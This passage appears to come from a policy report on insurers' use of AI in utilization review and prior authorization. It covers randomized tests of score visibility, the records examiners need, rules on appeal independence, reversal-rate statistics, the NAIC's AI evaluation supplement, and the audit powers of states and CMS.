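Regular sampling would also give the insurer human decisions on cases the software classifies as easy. Without them, a model trained on reviewers' decisions would have data only from requests it had classified as uncertain.

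### Hiding the score at random

The reviewer's screen may show the score as well as the request. To find out whether seeing the score affects her decisions, the insurer can hide it in a random half of cases. Unlike planting a false recommendation, this gives the reviewer no wrong information, so an insurer could do it with live cases, as long as the screen still shows any warning that a case is urgent. The software should randomize by case rather than by reviewer, so that each reviewer decides some cases with the score and some without it.

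Suppose reviewers decide 300 cases with the score visible and deny 54 of them (18%). They decide another 300 with the score hidden and deny 36 (12%). The difference is 6 percentage points, with a standard error of the square root of (0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 300) + (0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 300), or about 2.9 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 0.3 to 11.7 points.

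This is reasonable evidence that showing the score increased denials, because random assignment makes other explanations unlikely. It is weak evidence of the size of the effect, because the interval runs from about 1 to about 35 extra denials per 300 cases. With two fewer denials in the first group, the interval would have included zero. The insurer would need about 1,080 cases in each group to narrow it to 3 percentage points either way.

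The result doesn't show that the 18 additional denials were wrong. The score may have prompted reviewers to look harder and find real problems, which is how UnitedHealthcare explained its own test. Blind second reviews of cases from both groups could help show whether the additional denials were justified. The result also doesn't identify which patients would have been approved for care if the score had been hidden, or which reviewers the score influenced.

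It also doesn't measure the effect of routing, since the software had already sent all 600 cases to a person. Even with the score hidden, a reviewer may know that a case reached her because it failed automatic approval, which could make her more suspicious. Mixing in automatically approved cases, as in the random sample, would weaken this cue.

A score can change who gets care without changing the overall denial rate. In a hypothetical set of cases, half have low scores and half have high ones. With scores hidden, reviewers deny 20% of the low-scoring cases and 16% of the high-scoring ones. With scores visible, they deny 30% and 6%. The overall rate is 18% both times. The insurer should therefore compare denial rates within each range of scores as well as overall.

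### What a record of ranking needs

An examiner cannot do any of this analysis if the record begins when the medical director opens the file, so the insurer also has to store what happened before then.

| Item | What to keep | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The value at the time, what it predicts, the software version, and whether the reviewer saw it | Comparing patients with similar scores |
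| Threshold | The value, the date of each change, who asked for it and why | Checking whether denials rose after a change |
| Place in the queue | The position on arrival, later moves, and any change from urgent to standard | Finding requests that others repeatedly overtook |
| Waiting time | The times of submission, first human review and decision | Separating the wait for a reviewer from the review itself |
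| Results by patient group | Approvals, denials and waits by age, disability, diagnosis and type of care | Finding harm that an overall average conceals |

The software already produces most of this data, so storing it costs little. The reason for a threshold change is harder to record because somebody has to write it down. If a vendor sets the threshold, the insurer also needs the vendor's log, because the former employees claim that EviCore made some changes without its clients' knowledge.

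An average waiting time can hide long waits for requests that people review. Aetna's *Evicore*, a set of statistics on utilization review, gives an average of 2.3 days between the submission of a request and the decision. The average would be the same if, hypothetically, software approved 80% of requests instantly and the remaining patients waited 11.5 days. Insurers should therefore report waits for automatic and human decisions separately.

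An overall denial rate can also hide a large increase for one type of care. According to the Senate staff report, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all prior authorization requests in Medicare Advantage rose only from 7.3% to 7.6% between 2019 and 2022, while its rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% to 22.7%.

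## Appeals as a check on the first decision

Federal rules gave patients a right to a second reviewer who is independent of the first long before any state regulated AI in utilization review. The rules define independence by who the second reviewer is and whom she reports to, which an examiner can check with two names and an organisation chart. But they don't consider whether both reviewers use the same software.

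### Who may hear an appeal

The strictest wording is in the federal claims rule for employer plans, section 2560.503-1 of title 29 in the eCFR. The person who decides the appeal can't be the person who made the denial or that person's subordinate. The review also must not "afford deference" to the denial, so the reviewer has to decide whether the plan should cover the care rather than whether the denial was reasonable.

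If the denial involved a medical judgment, the person reviewing the appeal must consult a health professional trained in the relevant field. That professional can't be someone the plan consulted about the first decision, or that person's subordinate. The person reviewing the appeal must also consider everything the patient submits, whether or not the first reviewer saw it.

The Labor Department adopted these standards in 2000, after some employers had objected to the cost of a separate decision-maker and commenters had asked what kind of "independence" the medical consultant needed. The department answered in the Federal Register (2000) that the consultant must not be anyone consulted on the first decision, or a subordinate of anyone who was. It presented this as a balance between patients' interest in a full review and plans' need to limit the cost. An insurer can therefore satisfy the rule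 with two of its own physicians who apply the same criteria.

Other programmes have similar rules:

| Coverage | Who may decide the appeal | What happens if the plan upholds the denial |
|---|---|---|
| Employer plans | Neither the person who made the denial nor a subordinate | The patient can ask for external review |
| Medicare Advantage | Someone not involved in the first decision | The case goes automatically to an independent entity |
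| Medicaid managed care | No one involved at an earlier level, and no subordinate of such a person | No automatic external medical review |

The Medicare Advantage wording comes from section 422.590 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the Medicaid wording comes from section 438.406, as reproduced by FindLaw. The Medicare Advantage sentence doesn't mention subordinates, but a plan can still exclude them from reviewing appeals. Network Health's *Grievance Appeal Resolution Policy Medicare Advantage Part C* excludes them and requires a reviewer from the same or a similar specialty.

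The ERISA rule allows state external review if the reviewer is not the insurer, the plan, its fiduciaries, the employer, or an employee or agent of any of them. Patients don't have to go through the state procedure before they sue.

In Medicare Advantage, the patient doesn't have to request independent review. If a plan misses the deadline for an expedited appeal, the delay counts as a refusal, and the plan must send the file to the independent entity within 24 hours. That entity must give specific reasons for its decision, under a section of the Code of Federal Regulations (1998). If it doesn't fully reverse the denial, it must also tell the patient about her right to a hearing before a judge, which depends on the amount of money at stake.

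### Two reviewers and one summary

Suppose an employer plan denies coverage for a woman's back operation. The software's summary left out a neurologist's note that her left leg is getting weaker. She appeals, and a second physician, who has never met the first reviewer, reads the same summary and recommendation and upholds the denial.

The insurer has a good argument that this review was independent. The rule excludes the "individual" who made the denial and that individual's subordinates, and software is neither. The Labor Department could have defined independence more broadly in 2000 but chose a definition about people. Two reviewers may also share the clinical criteria, the patient's scans and the insurer's training, and nobody thinks this invalidates the second review. The same rule also requires plans to have safeguards that keep decisions consistent for similar patients, and a shared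 tool might help with that.

The patient's lawyer would rely on the ban on deference. If the first reviewer adopted the AI's recommendation, a second reviewer who adopts it too has in effect deferred to the first decision. The plan couldn't have consulted the same specialist for both reviews, so it would be odd if it could rely on the same AI advice for both. The insurer's point about consistency is also weaker than it looks, because the rule requires consistency between similar patients, not between two reviews of one patient.

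Her best argument, though, is that the reviewer may not have considered the neurologist's note. If she sent it with her appeal, the reviewer had to take it into account, but a summary written before the appeal can't contain it, and even an updated summary might leave it out. This argument doesn't depend on whether software can be "independent".

A shared summary therefore seems acceptable under the ERISA rule if the second reviewer also reads the patient's documents. A shared recommendation or score is harder to defend when the second reviewer follows it without a reason of her own. A patient challenging that kind of review has a weaker case under the Medicare Advantage and Medicaid provisions above, which exclude people who took part in the earlier decision but contain no rule about deference.

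In May 2026 KFF wrote that no federal guidance or updated regulation had yet interpreted "full and fair" review for AI tools. The rulings in the Cigna and nH Predict lawsuits don't settle how that standard applies to AI either, because they concern how the insurers made their original decisions and what evidence the insurers must produce.

Oklahoma's Medicaid agency, OHCA, requires managed care plans to have medical staff decide appeals. Under its rule *External medical review and clinical expertise* (2023), the plans may not use "any automated claim review software or other automated functionality" for these decisions. The rule separately treats a reviewer as biased if she, or someone she reports to, took part in an earlier decision. OHCA kept the ban on automation in a 2024 revision.

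The Oklahoma Statutes (2023) contained the same ban. The legislature has since amended that law, effective November 2025, and Oklahoma Statutes' *Uniform procedures for review and appeal for adverse determinations* (2026) requires a licensed physician or, where appropriate, a mental health professional to review every appeal.

Read literally, the phrase "other automated functionality" in the agency's ban might include a program that searches a long fax for a patient's name. But the ban has a gap because it covers only software that the plan uses for the appeal. If a summary from the first review is still in the file, a second reviewer could read it without the plan running any software.

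The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 246* (2026) would have barred an insurer from using AI in any later review of a claim if the patient appealed because of the use of AI. The official digest describes a wider ban that covers every later review of an AI-assisted denial, but the bill's text might not have protected a patient who appealed on medical grounds alone.

The bill would also have presumed a denial invalid if AI had materially contributed to it, unless the insurer showed that a clinician made the decision "without reliance upon algorithmic output". Few insurers could prove this if the physician had seen the output. The bill would have covered some independent review organisations too, which makes sense because an outside reviewer could buy the same vendor's tool. The bill failed, and LegiList's *SB 246* (2026) lists its last action as a return to the Senate calendar on March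 23.

### Software on both sides of an appeal

An insurer can use software at several points in an appeal. Summarizing the file saves the most reading, but omissions from the summary do the most harm when they repeat those in the summary used for the first decision. A drafting tool can write the response but, as described earlier, may give a reason that nobody had for the decision.

A model trained on past appeals could also predict which denials the insurer will reverse. Patients would benefit if the insurer used these predictions to reopen doubtful denials without waiting for an appeal. But a figure such as "12% chance of reversal" beside the file would show the appeal reviewer what her colleagues usually decide rather than what this patient needs. Predicting which patients will appeal would be more dangerous, because an insurer could use the predictions to deny care to those least likely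 to object.

Little public evidence shows what insurers use. The Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund, an advocacy group that wants to bar AI from decisions that alter care, describes patent filings by subsidiaries of UnitedHealth Group. The filings cover technology that could write prior authorization requests, approve or deny them, appeal the denials automatically and review those appeals. The group acknowledges that a patent doesn't show that anyone has used the technology.

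Patients and doctors can use AI to appeal too. KFF describes systems that combine a patient's medical information with plan documents and clinical guidelines to generate an appeal letter. Some companies charge patients for this and others don't. These tools could help someone who is too ill to write an appeal. They could also misstate the patient's history, so the patient or her doctor needs to check the letter against the records.

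Easier appeals will make reversal rates harder to interpret. If an appeal letter takes two minutes to produce, people will probably appeal more of the denials that were wrong, but also more of those that were only doubtful. The reversal rate might then fall even though the quality of the insurer's first reviews hasn't changed.

### What to withhold from the second reviewer

An appeal can't be a completely blind second review, because the reviewer knows somebody denied the request, and the patient's letter usually explains why. For Medicare Advantage, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reconsideration defined* (1998) describes a reconsideration as a review of the denial and "the evidence and findings upon which it was based". A plan that permanently hid those findings from the second reviewer would withhold part of what the reviewer is supposed to examine.

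The plan can still control the order in which the second reviewer sees the material. She could start with the original records and anything the patient has added, and write down a first view. She would then see the first reviewer's reasons and any software summary the denial relied on. The score, the recommendation and any prediction that the denial will be reversed should stay hidden until then, and she doesn't need the prediction at all. A new summary from a different vendor can't fully replace the records, because both tools could miss the same badly scanned page.

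The appeal file should hold the same items as the first decision record, kept separately for each reviewer. It should also show when each document arrived, so that new evidence can be distinguished from old. If the decision is reversed, the file should give the reason, such as a new document, a different reading of the same file, a wrong criterion or a clerical error. Recording the reason takes a few seconds and would make reversal rates far more informative.

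Patients in employer plans can already ask for some of this, free of charge. The ERISA rule entitles them to anything "submitted, considered, or generated" in making the decision, even if nobody relied on it. A summary or score that software produced for a patient seems to qualify. But the Labor Department said in 2000 that it didn't intend for plans to create new systems just to produce documents for claimants, so a patient may get nothing if the insurer never saved the score.

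A new Colorado law requires organisations to tell the state where in utilization review they use AI, how humans oversee it and how they maintain audit information. If an insurer's answer covers appeals, the state could see whether the same AI system is used in both the first decision and the appeal.

### How often appeals succeed

Since March 2026, many insurers have had to publish the share of appealed denials they reverse. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the first year of figures from 14 large insurers. The figures cover standard (non-urgent) prior authorization requests in 2025 and exclude prescription drugs. The marketplace plans in the data are those sold to individuals through HealthCare.gov under the Affordable Care Act.

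| | Medicare Advantage | Medicaid managed care | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Appealed denials reversed | 67% | 47% | 43% |
| Lowest reversal rate | 40% (Kaiser Permanente) | 22% (CVS) | 16% (Health Care Service Corporation) |
| Highest reversal rate | Over 90% (Centene) | 81% (UnitedHealth) | 54% (Centene) |

KFF says patients rarely appeal in any of these markets. But insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, so the new figures don't show how rare appeals are. An insurer that reports a 0% reversal rate may have rejected every appeal or received none.

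For Medicare Advantage, older reporting rules provide the missing data. AHA's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients or their providers appealed 11.5% of denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and that insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials. That is about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, so insurers reversed 9% of all denials. They upheld another 2% on appeal, and nobody appealed the remaining 89%.

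The 2025 reversal figure of 67% covers only standard requests at the largest insurers, weighted by their enrolment, while the 2024 figure of 80.7% covers the whole market and counts partial reversals. The difference between them therefore doesn't mean that reversals fell.

### Why a high reversal rate doesn't prove the first review was empty

When an insurer reverses four out of five denials it reconsiders, one possible explanation is that nobody reviewed the claims properly the first time, but there are others.

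New documents are the most obvious reason an appeal can overturn a denial. Suppose a clinic forgets to attach the results of a scan, and a physician reads everything she has and denies the operation. The clinic sends the results with the appeal, and a second physician approves the operation. Both physicians may have been careful. The insurer could still be at fault if it should have asked for the results, but that's a different failure from signing a denial without reading the file.

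Appealed cases are also not typical of all denials. Doctors are more likely to spend time on appeals they expect to win, which pushes the reversal rate up. But selection can also push the rate down, because some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can.

Overturn rates also depend on how the appeal system is designed. According to KFF, the federal health department's inspector general has suggested that Medicare Advantage plans may review appeals more closely because an independent entity automatically reviews any denial they uphold. If so, part of the gap between the overturn rates of 67% in Medicare Advantage and 43% in the marketplace reflects more careful appeal reviews rather than worse initial decisions.

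For the same reason, a low reversal rate isn't reassuring on its own. An insurer that reverses 16% of appealed denials may have excellent first reviewers, or its second reviewers may be reading the same summaries and repeating the same mistakes. If shared software stopped appeals from catching those mistakes, the reversal rate would fall and the insurer's figures would look better.

### An example with 1,000 denials

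Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests. Patients appeal 100 of the denials, and the insurer reverses 80 of those. Assume for now that the insurer decided every appeal correctly, so 80 of the appealed denials were wrong and 20 were right. The total number of wrong denials then depends on how many of the 900 unappealed denials were also wrong.

| Wrong denials among the 900 | Wrong denials in total | Share of all 1,000 |
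|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 8% |
| 5% (45) | 125 | 12.5% |
| 20% (180) | 260 | 26% |
| 80% (720), as in the appealed cases | 800 | 80% |
| All | 980 | 98% |

The same two published percentages are therefore consistent with an error rate anywhere from 8% to 98%. People who quote a reversal rate as if it were the error rate for all denials assume that the fourth row is correct, usually without any evidence about unappealed cases.

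In this table, "wrong" means that the patient should have received the care. But an examiner judging the first reviewer needs to know whether the denial was wrong given the file at the time. If 60 of the 80 reversals depended on new documents, and those 60 denials were reasonable without them, only 20 reversals show a mistake on the original file, and the possible range becomes 2% to 92%. If some of the 20 upheld denials were also wrong, perhaps because both reviews relied on the same summary, the upper limits rise further.

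Reviewing a sample of unappealed denials would narrow this range considerably. Suppose a large insurer has the same rates and asks outside physicians to review 200 randomly chosen unappealed denials. If they find that 20 of the patients (10%) should have received the care, the 95% confidence interval for the share of unappealed denials that were wrong is about 6% to 14%. Including the 8% of all denials already reversed on appeal, the total is roughly 13% to 21% of all denials.

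Even an exact error rate wouldn't show whether the first reviewers had decided independently, but individual reversals can be more revealing. If the second reviewer in the back-surgery case had approved the operation because of the neurologist's note, which had been in the file from the start but not in the software's summary, an examiner would have good reason to ask whether the first reviewer had opened the note.

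## What regulators can demand, and where their powers stop

Regulators can make an insurer hand over evidence that it would not publish on its own, and sometimes evidence that it would rather not collect. Their demands fall into roughly four levels. The easiest to meet is a written policy that physicians make every denial. The next two are proof that a qualified person signed each denial and records of overrides, the cases in which a reviewer rejected the software's recommendation. The hardest to meet is measured performance, such as the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch in a seeded-error test.

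An insurer can do well at one level of evidence and badly at the next. Its policy may be excellent while its physicians sign every decision they are given. An insurer that can show ten impressive cases of reviewers overriding the AI may still have missed a thousand other errors. Most of the formal instruments let regulators obtain policies and signatures. A few could let them obtain more, depending on how hard an examiner pushes and what records the insurer has kept.

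### NAIC's model bulletin

The NAIC adopted its *Model Bulletin on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* in December 2023. A model bulletin is a template for a notice that a state's insurance commissioner can send to insurers. The notice explains how the commissioner interprets existing law but doesn't create new law. Roughly half the states have adopted this one, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*.

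*NAIC AI Model Bulletin Guides Ethical AI Use in Insurance Industry* describes the bulletin's four sections as the legal basis, the definitions, the regulators' expectations, and oversight and examination. Regulators mainly expect insurers to have a written programme for the responsible use of AI, covering governance, risk controls and third-party software. Insurers should test their systems, and their vendor contracts should let them audit the vendor and require it to cooperate with regulators. The last section lists the records that a state may request in an investigation or market conduct examination. Optro's *NAIC AI Model Bulletin*, written by a software vendor for compliance teams, recommends starting with that list because it shows what an insurer must be able to produce.

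All this gives an examiner a policy and some test results for the models. It may do less for human review than it seems to. Under the bulletin, insurers are to match their controls to the risk, and the extent of human involvement in the final decision is one factor in that risk. This makes sense for comparing an automatic denial with a reviewed one, but an insurer could rate its software as lower risk because a physician signs every denial, and then test the software less before anyone has checked whether the physician catches its mistakes.

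### What examiners ask in the four exhibits

NAIC's Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group wrote a set of optional questionnaires to help examiners use the bulletin. It first called them the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and later renamed them the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*. The table follows a draft of the supplement that took account of early feedback from a pilot.

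| Exhibit | What the insurer provides | What it reveals about human review |
|---|---|---|
| A | Counts of AI systems by business area, with a row for utilization review and prior authorization | How many models have a "direct consumer impact", which leaves out models that only support a decision |
| B | Its governance programme, as a narrative or a checklist | In the narrative, "whether there is a human in the loop" |
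| C | Details of high-risk models: version, purpose, limits, testing, past regulatory action | Whether each model automates, augments or supports decisions |
| D | The types and sources of data in the models | Nothing directly |

The question about a human in the loop appears only in the narrative form of Exhibit B. The checklist covers 16 processes, from employee training to consumer complaints, but not human review of decisions. An insurer that received only the checklist could complete it without mentioning its reviewers.

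Even in the narrative, an insurer can answer the question with "yes, a physician reviews every denial." Examiners learn more from the other details they request: whether the system handles high volumes, how the company finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. Suppose 20 physicians share 600 doubtful cases in an eight-hour day, an average of 16 minutes per case. If the insurer installs summarising software and keeps ten physicians, the average falls to eight minutes. Those physicians might still be reading everything that matters, but the examiner now has a reason to ask which part of the review the software took over.

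Exhibit C also has a gap, because the insurer sets the criteria for "high-risk". The insurer could argue that a tool for recommending denials makes no automated decisions and so doesn't belong in the exhibit. An examiner could reasonably reply that the draft tells regulators to ask for "inherent risk", meaning risk before any controls. A physician's review is a control, so an insurer that rates the tool as low-risk because of that review hasn't rated its inherent risk. This reply is a little awkward, though, because the draft defines inherent risk as a risk of economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting and doesn't mention harm to patients.

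The testing questions in Exhibit C, like those in the NAIC survey of insurers, are about the model and not the people who use it.

Exhibit D lists 25 types of data, including medical information and household composition. In the case of the 79-year-old woman with the broken hip, an examiner could use it to find out whether a tool that predicts her length of stay has data on who lives with her. If it doesn't, a physician has to supply that fact, and the examiner can check the reviewers' files for it.

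### The pilot in 12 states

Twelve states tried the questionnaires from March to September 2026. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* lists them as California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin.

NAIC is an association of regulators and has no power over insurers itself. Michael Humphreys, who chaired the working group, said in November 2025 that NAIC couldn't require states to join the pilot either, according to the minutes in NAIC's *2025 Fall National Meeting* (2025). But a state that joined could use its own examination authority, and Foley & Lardner warned insurers that they might have to take part.

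Some states built the NAIC's AI Systems Evaluation Tool into planned examinations, while others sent it as a separate questionnaire, with questions added or changed, according to Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026). Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* describes training for the participating states and monthly calls to prevent duplicate requests. July minutes from the NAIC (2026) show that some states hadn't yet sent any inquiries because they were waiting for scheduled examinations.

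The working group published version 5.0 for comment on August 31, before the results were complete, and closed the comment period on September 29, the day before the survey of participating companies was due to end. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reported that some states might not finish by September 30. Early feedback was probably enough to find confusing questions and excessive requests. NAIC staff noted in their summary of changes, *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, that companies had often received several exhibits during the field test. Later drafts suggest that regulators start with Exhibit A and move to the other exhibits only if the answers justify it.

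The pilot was much less suited to finding out how reviewers behave. Its purpose was to improve the questions, and the answers are confidential. A state may have learned that an insurer's medical directors approve almost every recommended denial, but patients and other insurers wouldn't find out.

### What the industry objected to

In its letter *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (Gyger, Leifer and Bayerle, 2025), the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) asked that participation be voluntary for both regulators and companies, that companies face no punitive measures during the pilot, and that regulators not use the findings in later examinations in a way that unfairly prejudiced those companies. It also wanted stronger confidentiality, fewer duplicate requests and no Exhibit D.

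Protecting insurers from penalties is a reasonable way to get candid answers about an untested form. It is harder to defend if the answers show that an insurer has been denying care unlawfully, since the regulator would have to ignore conduct it is supposed to stop. However, NAIC (2026) stated that the pilot did not prevent states from taking other regulatory action on AI.

ACLI's marked-up draft also appears to delete the question about AI uses that affect consumers, which later became the question where examiners ask about a human in the loop. Deleting it would have protected weak human review, though the letter contains no sign that ACLI intended this. ACLI argued generally that the form was too broad and burdensome.

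Health insurers were more concerned with procedure. LaCosta Wix of America's Health Insurance Plans, their main trade group, asked how states would choose companies and whether several commissioners might examine one insurer at once. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, replied that companies could also use the form to audit themselves. In *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, Hilton describes heavy criticism from trade groups at the next month's meeting, where Ommen said ten insurers were set to take part.

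Consumer representatives wanted more than a questionnaire. Peter Kochenburger, a law professor, asked what had happened to a proposed model law that might give people a right to review and correct the information insurers use. Eric Ellsworth of Checkbook Health asked who is in charge when AI issues a determination, and how much authority its information has compared with a human process. Most of the state laws on AI denials depend on that question. Humphreys suggested returning to Ellsworth's question later and asked for line-by-line comments on the draft.

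### Version 7.0 and the November vote

After more than 20 comment letters on version 6.0, the working group circulated version 7.0, which deals with human review much more directly. According to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), regulators should consider:

- whether the reviewer is truly able to change a decision or refer it upward, and whether the company's records contain cases in which she overrode the software;
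- whether she has the experience and qualifications to evaluate how the tool performs;
- whether the company can show that the review process works, through measures such as override and escalation rates.

In the first of these, regulators ask for information on overrides more clearly than in any earlier draft. A medical director who has full authority on paper to override the software, but has never done so in 5,000 cases, will now have to explain why. She may have a good explanation, such as that the software is very accurate, but the examiner can test it.

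The suggested measures are weaker. An override rate is 100% minus the agreement rate, so it has the same faults. It also doesn't show whether physicians overrode approvals or denials. Suppose software recommends 900 approvals and 100 denials, and physicians override 20 recommendations, a rate of 2%. If all 20 were approvals that physicians changed to denials, then every recommended denial went through and no patient benefited from the review. An examiner should ask for separate override rates for recommended approvals and recommended denials.

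An escalation rate measures how often a reviewer passes a case to someone else. Nurses who refer every doubtful case to a physician will have a high rate even if the physician then signs off on all of them. A rate close to zero is still useful, because it suggests that reviewers have a way to disagree but don't use it.

Version 7.0 also encourages regulators to ask for documents that corroborate what management tells them. For example, if an insurer says its physicians are free to disagree with the AI, an examiner could ask for 20 cases in which they did. But the working group declined to adopt the formal standards of evidence that several commenters had proposed. It left examiners to decide, with the help of NAIC's existing handbooks, when a company's own answer is enough. States may therefore differ on whether to accept an insurer's written assurance or review its case files.

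Another change could exempt the software in some of the best-known disputes from the questions. Regulators may now exclude rule-based systems, fixed formulas and some simple statistical models, on the ground that rate filings already provide enough oversight of them. Insurers use rate filings to justify their prices. A rule that matches diagnosis codes to procedures, as Cigna's PxDx does, wouldn't normally appear in one, so the reason for the exclusion doesn't apply to it. The exclusion is optional, and an examiner of health insurers would do well not to use it for claims or prior authorization.

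Other changes are more helpful. The working group added prior authorization to its examples of direct consumer impact. It also kept questions about unsanctioned AI use and general-purpose assistants, despite the industry's objections. These questions matter for human review because a hurried physician could paste therapy notes into an ordinary chatbot and ask whether the stay is necessary, and the insurer's decision record would show no AI recommendation.

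The working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at NAIC's meeting in Texas on November 14 to 17, 2026. Legal 500's article is dated November 18 but still describes the vote as upcoming, so it doesn't show whether NAIC adopted the text. If adopted, the supplement would become the standard form for such inquiries but not law, and each state would still choose whether and how to use it.

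### Powers written into state law

Some legislatures have given regulators more direct powers. In Texas, the insurance commissioner may at any time inspect an automated system that a company uses for utilization review. In Washington, the state may audit an insurer's policies on AI and receives the yearly figures on AI-aided denials. Utah requires insurers to disclose their use of AI to the regulator.

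Utah's disclosure and Washington's annual figure help regulators decide which insurers to examine, but they don't show what the reviewers did. If an insurer reports that AI helped with 5% of its denials one year and 70% the next, the state has good reason to examine it, though the change may only reflect a new way of counting.

The Texas power goes furthest because an inspector could ask to see recommendations and final decisions side by side. But if the company never stored the recommendations, an inspector who arrives unannounced will find only a list of denials with physicians' names.

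How the inspector selects files also matters. Suppose physicians override 2% of recommendations and she pulls 40 files at random. The chance that she sees no override is 0.98^40, or about 45%. A sample drawn only from denials, like NCQA's, would miss every recommended denial that a physician rejected. She should ask for a complete list of cases in which the recommendation and the decision differ, and choose files from it.

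California's 2024 law on AI in utilization review combines several of these powers. The software must be open to state inspection, and the insurer's written policies must disclose how it uses and oversees the software. State guidance from May 2025 covers the policies regulators expect. The insurer must also periodically review the software's performance, use and outcomes. Regulators could reasonably read "outcomes" to include what happens after a physician sees a wrong recommendation, and could then ask for test results. But a narrower reading, under which the insurer checks only the software's accuracy, fits the wording just as easily.

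California's Department of Insurance has invited insurers, researchers and consumers to answer a survey on responsible AI and has scheduled a public workshop for December 15, 2026, according to NewsBreak's *California Insurance Commissioner Lara Launches Statewide Effort to Establish Consumer Safeguards*. The survey answers will inform future policy but won't provide evidence about an individual insurer's reviewers.

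### Medicare and Medicaid audits

CMS checks Medicare Advantage plans through program audits. Once notified, a plan submits complete lists of its coverage decisions and appeals, which CMS calls universes. Auditors check the lists for late decisions and choose cases to examine, usually those that look most likely to reveal a problem. The plan then produces each file, including the request, the medical records and the notice. For a denial on medical grounds, it must show that a physician or another suitable professional reviewed the case.

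This is a stronger check than a questionnaire because the auditors see real files and consider whether the clinical decision was appropriate. They can find a bad denial without knowing whether the software, the physician or a missing document caused it, so they learn little about whether the physician decided independently of the software. The procedure doesn't appear to require auditors to compare the software's recommendation with the physician's decision or ask another physician to decide the case blind. A targeted sample is an efficient way to find mistakes that need correcting, but it can't give an error rate for all the plan's denials.

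CMS could go further with fairly small changes. It could require plans to add two columns to the lists, one for the software's recommendation and one for whether the reviewer saw it. Auditors could then identify every override before opening a file.

In Medicaid, a state can require the same information through its contracts with managed care plans. A contract has an advantage over a statute because the state can specify the exact records and treat a missing one as a breach. MACPAC, which found that states know little about their plans' software, can recommend such changes but has no authority to inspect plans or require them to keep records.

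### Who can obtain what today

| Evidence | Who can obtain it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A policy | States that use the NAIC bulletin; California and Washington under their own laws; CMS; state Medicaid agencies by contract | None, but it shows only what the insurer intends |
| A signature | CMS in program audits; states that examine files; the Labor Department for self-insured employer plans | It shows who took responsibility, not how she decided |
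| Overrides | Texas inspectors, and examiners elsewhere who use version 7.0 or ask similar questions | The insurer may not have stored its recommendations |
| Measured performance | Potentially any examiner, if the insurer has run tests | No US regulator appears to require the tests routinely |

A regulator can get different levels of evidence from different insurers. An examiner can request far more from a company that saves every recommendation and runs seeded-error tests than from one that records only the reviewer's name and the time of review. Careful companies therefore expose themselves to more criticism. If a company's test shows that its reviewers miss 20% of planted errors, an examiner can criticize that result, but would have no such result to criticize at a company that never tested. Regulators could reduce this problem by treating the absence of tests as a finding and by giving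 insurers time to fix the weaknesses their own tests reveal.

### Few public penalties

No regulator appears to have publicly issued a fine or formal finding over a physician's failure to review a software recommendation independently. Optro wrote that nobody had publicly reported a formal enforcement action under an adopted version of the NAIC bulletin by the first quarter of 2026. A vendor's article is weak evidence that there were no such actions, and the pilot states may have acted since then.

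Regulators may also have acted in private. In Exhibit C, they ask whether a company has faced any action over a model. The examples include informal agreements and voluntary compliance plans as well as fines. An insurer could have agreed to change its review process after an examination without the public learning of it.

The absence of fines is poor evidence that reviews are good. Many of the state laws on reviewers took effect only in 2026 or start in 2027, and to enforce them an examiner would have to prove what a physician relied on. Regulators can much more easily penalise a late notice, a missing credential or a process with no reviewer at all, as in the Labor Department's case against UMR. Insurers may therefore put more effort into deadlines and signatures than into checking whether their physicians catch errors.

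In June 2025, insurers' trade groups announced a pledge on prior authorization, which included a commitment that medical professionals would continue to review any request an insurer declines to approve on clinical grounds. The pledge is voluntary, so a regulator can't fine a company merely for breaking it. A medical professional's signature on every denial would be enough to satisfy it. The promise would have more force if an insurer repeated it in its members' plan documents. The surviving claims against Cigna and UnitedHealth depend largely on promises of that kind.

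### Plans that a state can't reach

ERISA lets states regulate insurance but doesn't let them treat a self-insured employer plan as an insurer. Suppose two women in Arizona have cards from the same insurer and each breaks a hip. The same medical director, using the same software, denies coverage for both their stays. One woman's employer buys insurance, while the other's pays its employees' claims itself and hires the insurer to administer them. Arizona's insurance department can examine the first denial under the state's independent-judgment rule. It probably can't apply that rule to the second, which falls to the Labor Department.

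The state couldn't order the employer's plan to reopen the second woman's denial, but its examination may still help her indirectly. If examiners find that the medical director follows wrong recommendations in insured cases, the director probably follows them in the other cases too, and an insurer that repairs the process is unlikely to repair it for only half its members. According to Mondaq, the NAIC supplement could also indirectly regulate the outside administrators and other third parties that insurers use.

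Congress could close the gap by amending ERISA. The Labor Department could partly close it sooner by explaining how its existing requirement of a full and fair review applies to software. Either step would give millions of workers a rule that doesn't depend on how their employer pays for coverage.

State regulators face a similar barrier with Medicare Advantage. Federal standards override most state laws for these plans, leaving states in control mainly of licensing and solvency. State rules on which materials a reviewer must consider, or on the reviewer's independent judgment, therefore don't protect the 79-year-old in a Medicare Advantage plan. Her state's insurance department generally can't ask whether the physician reviewing her case decided independently, even if CMS doesn't ask.

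### The executive order against state AI laws

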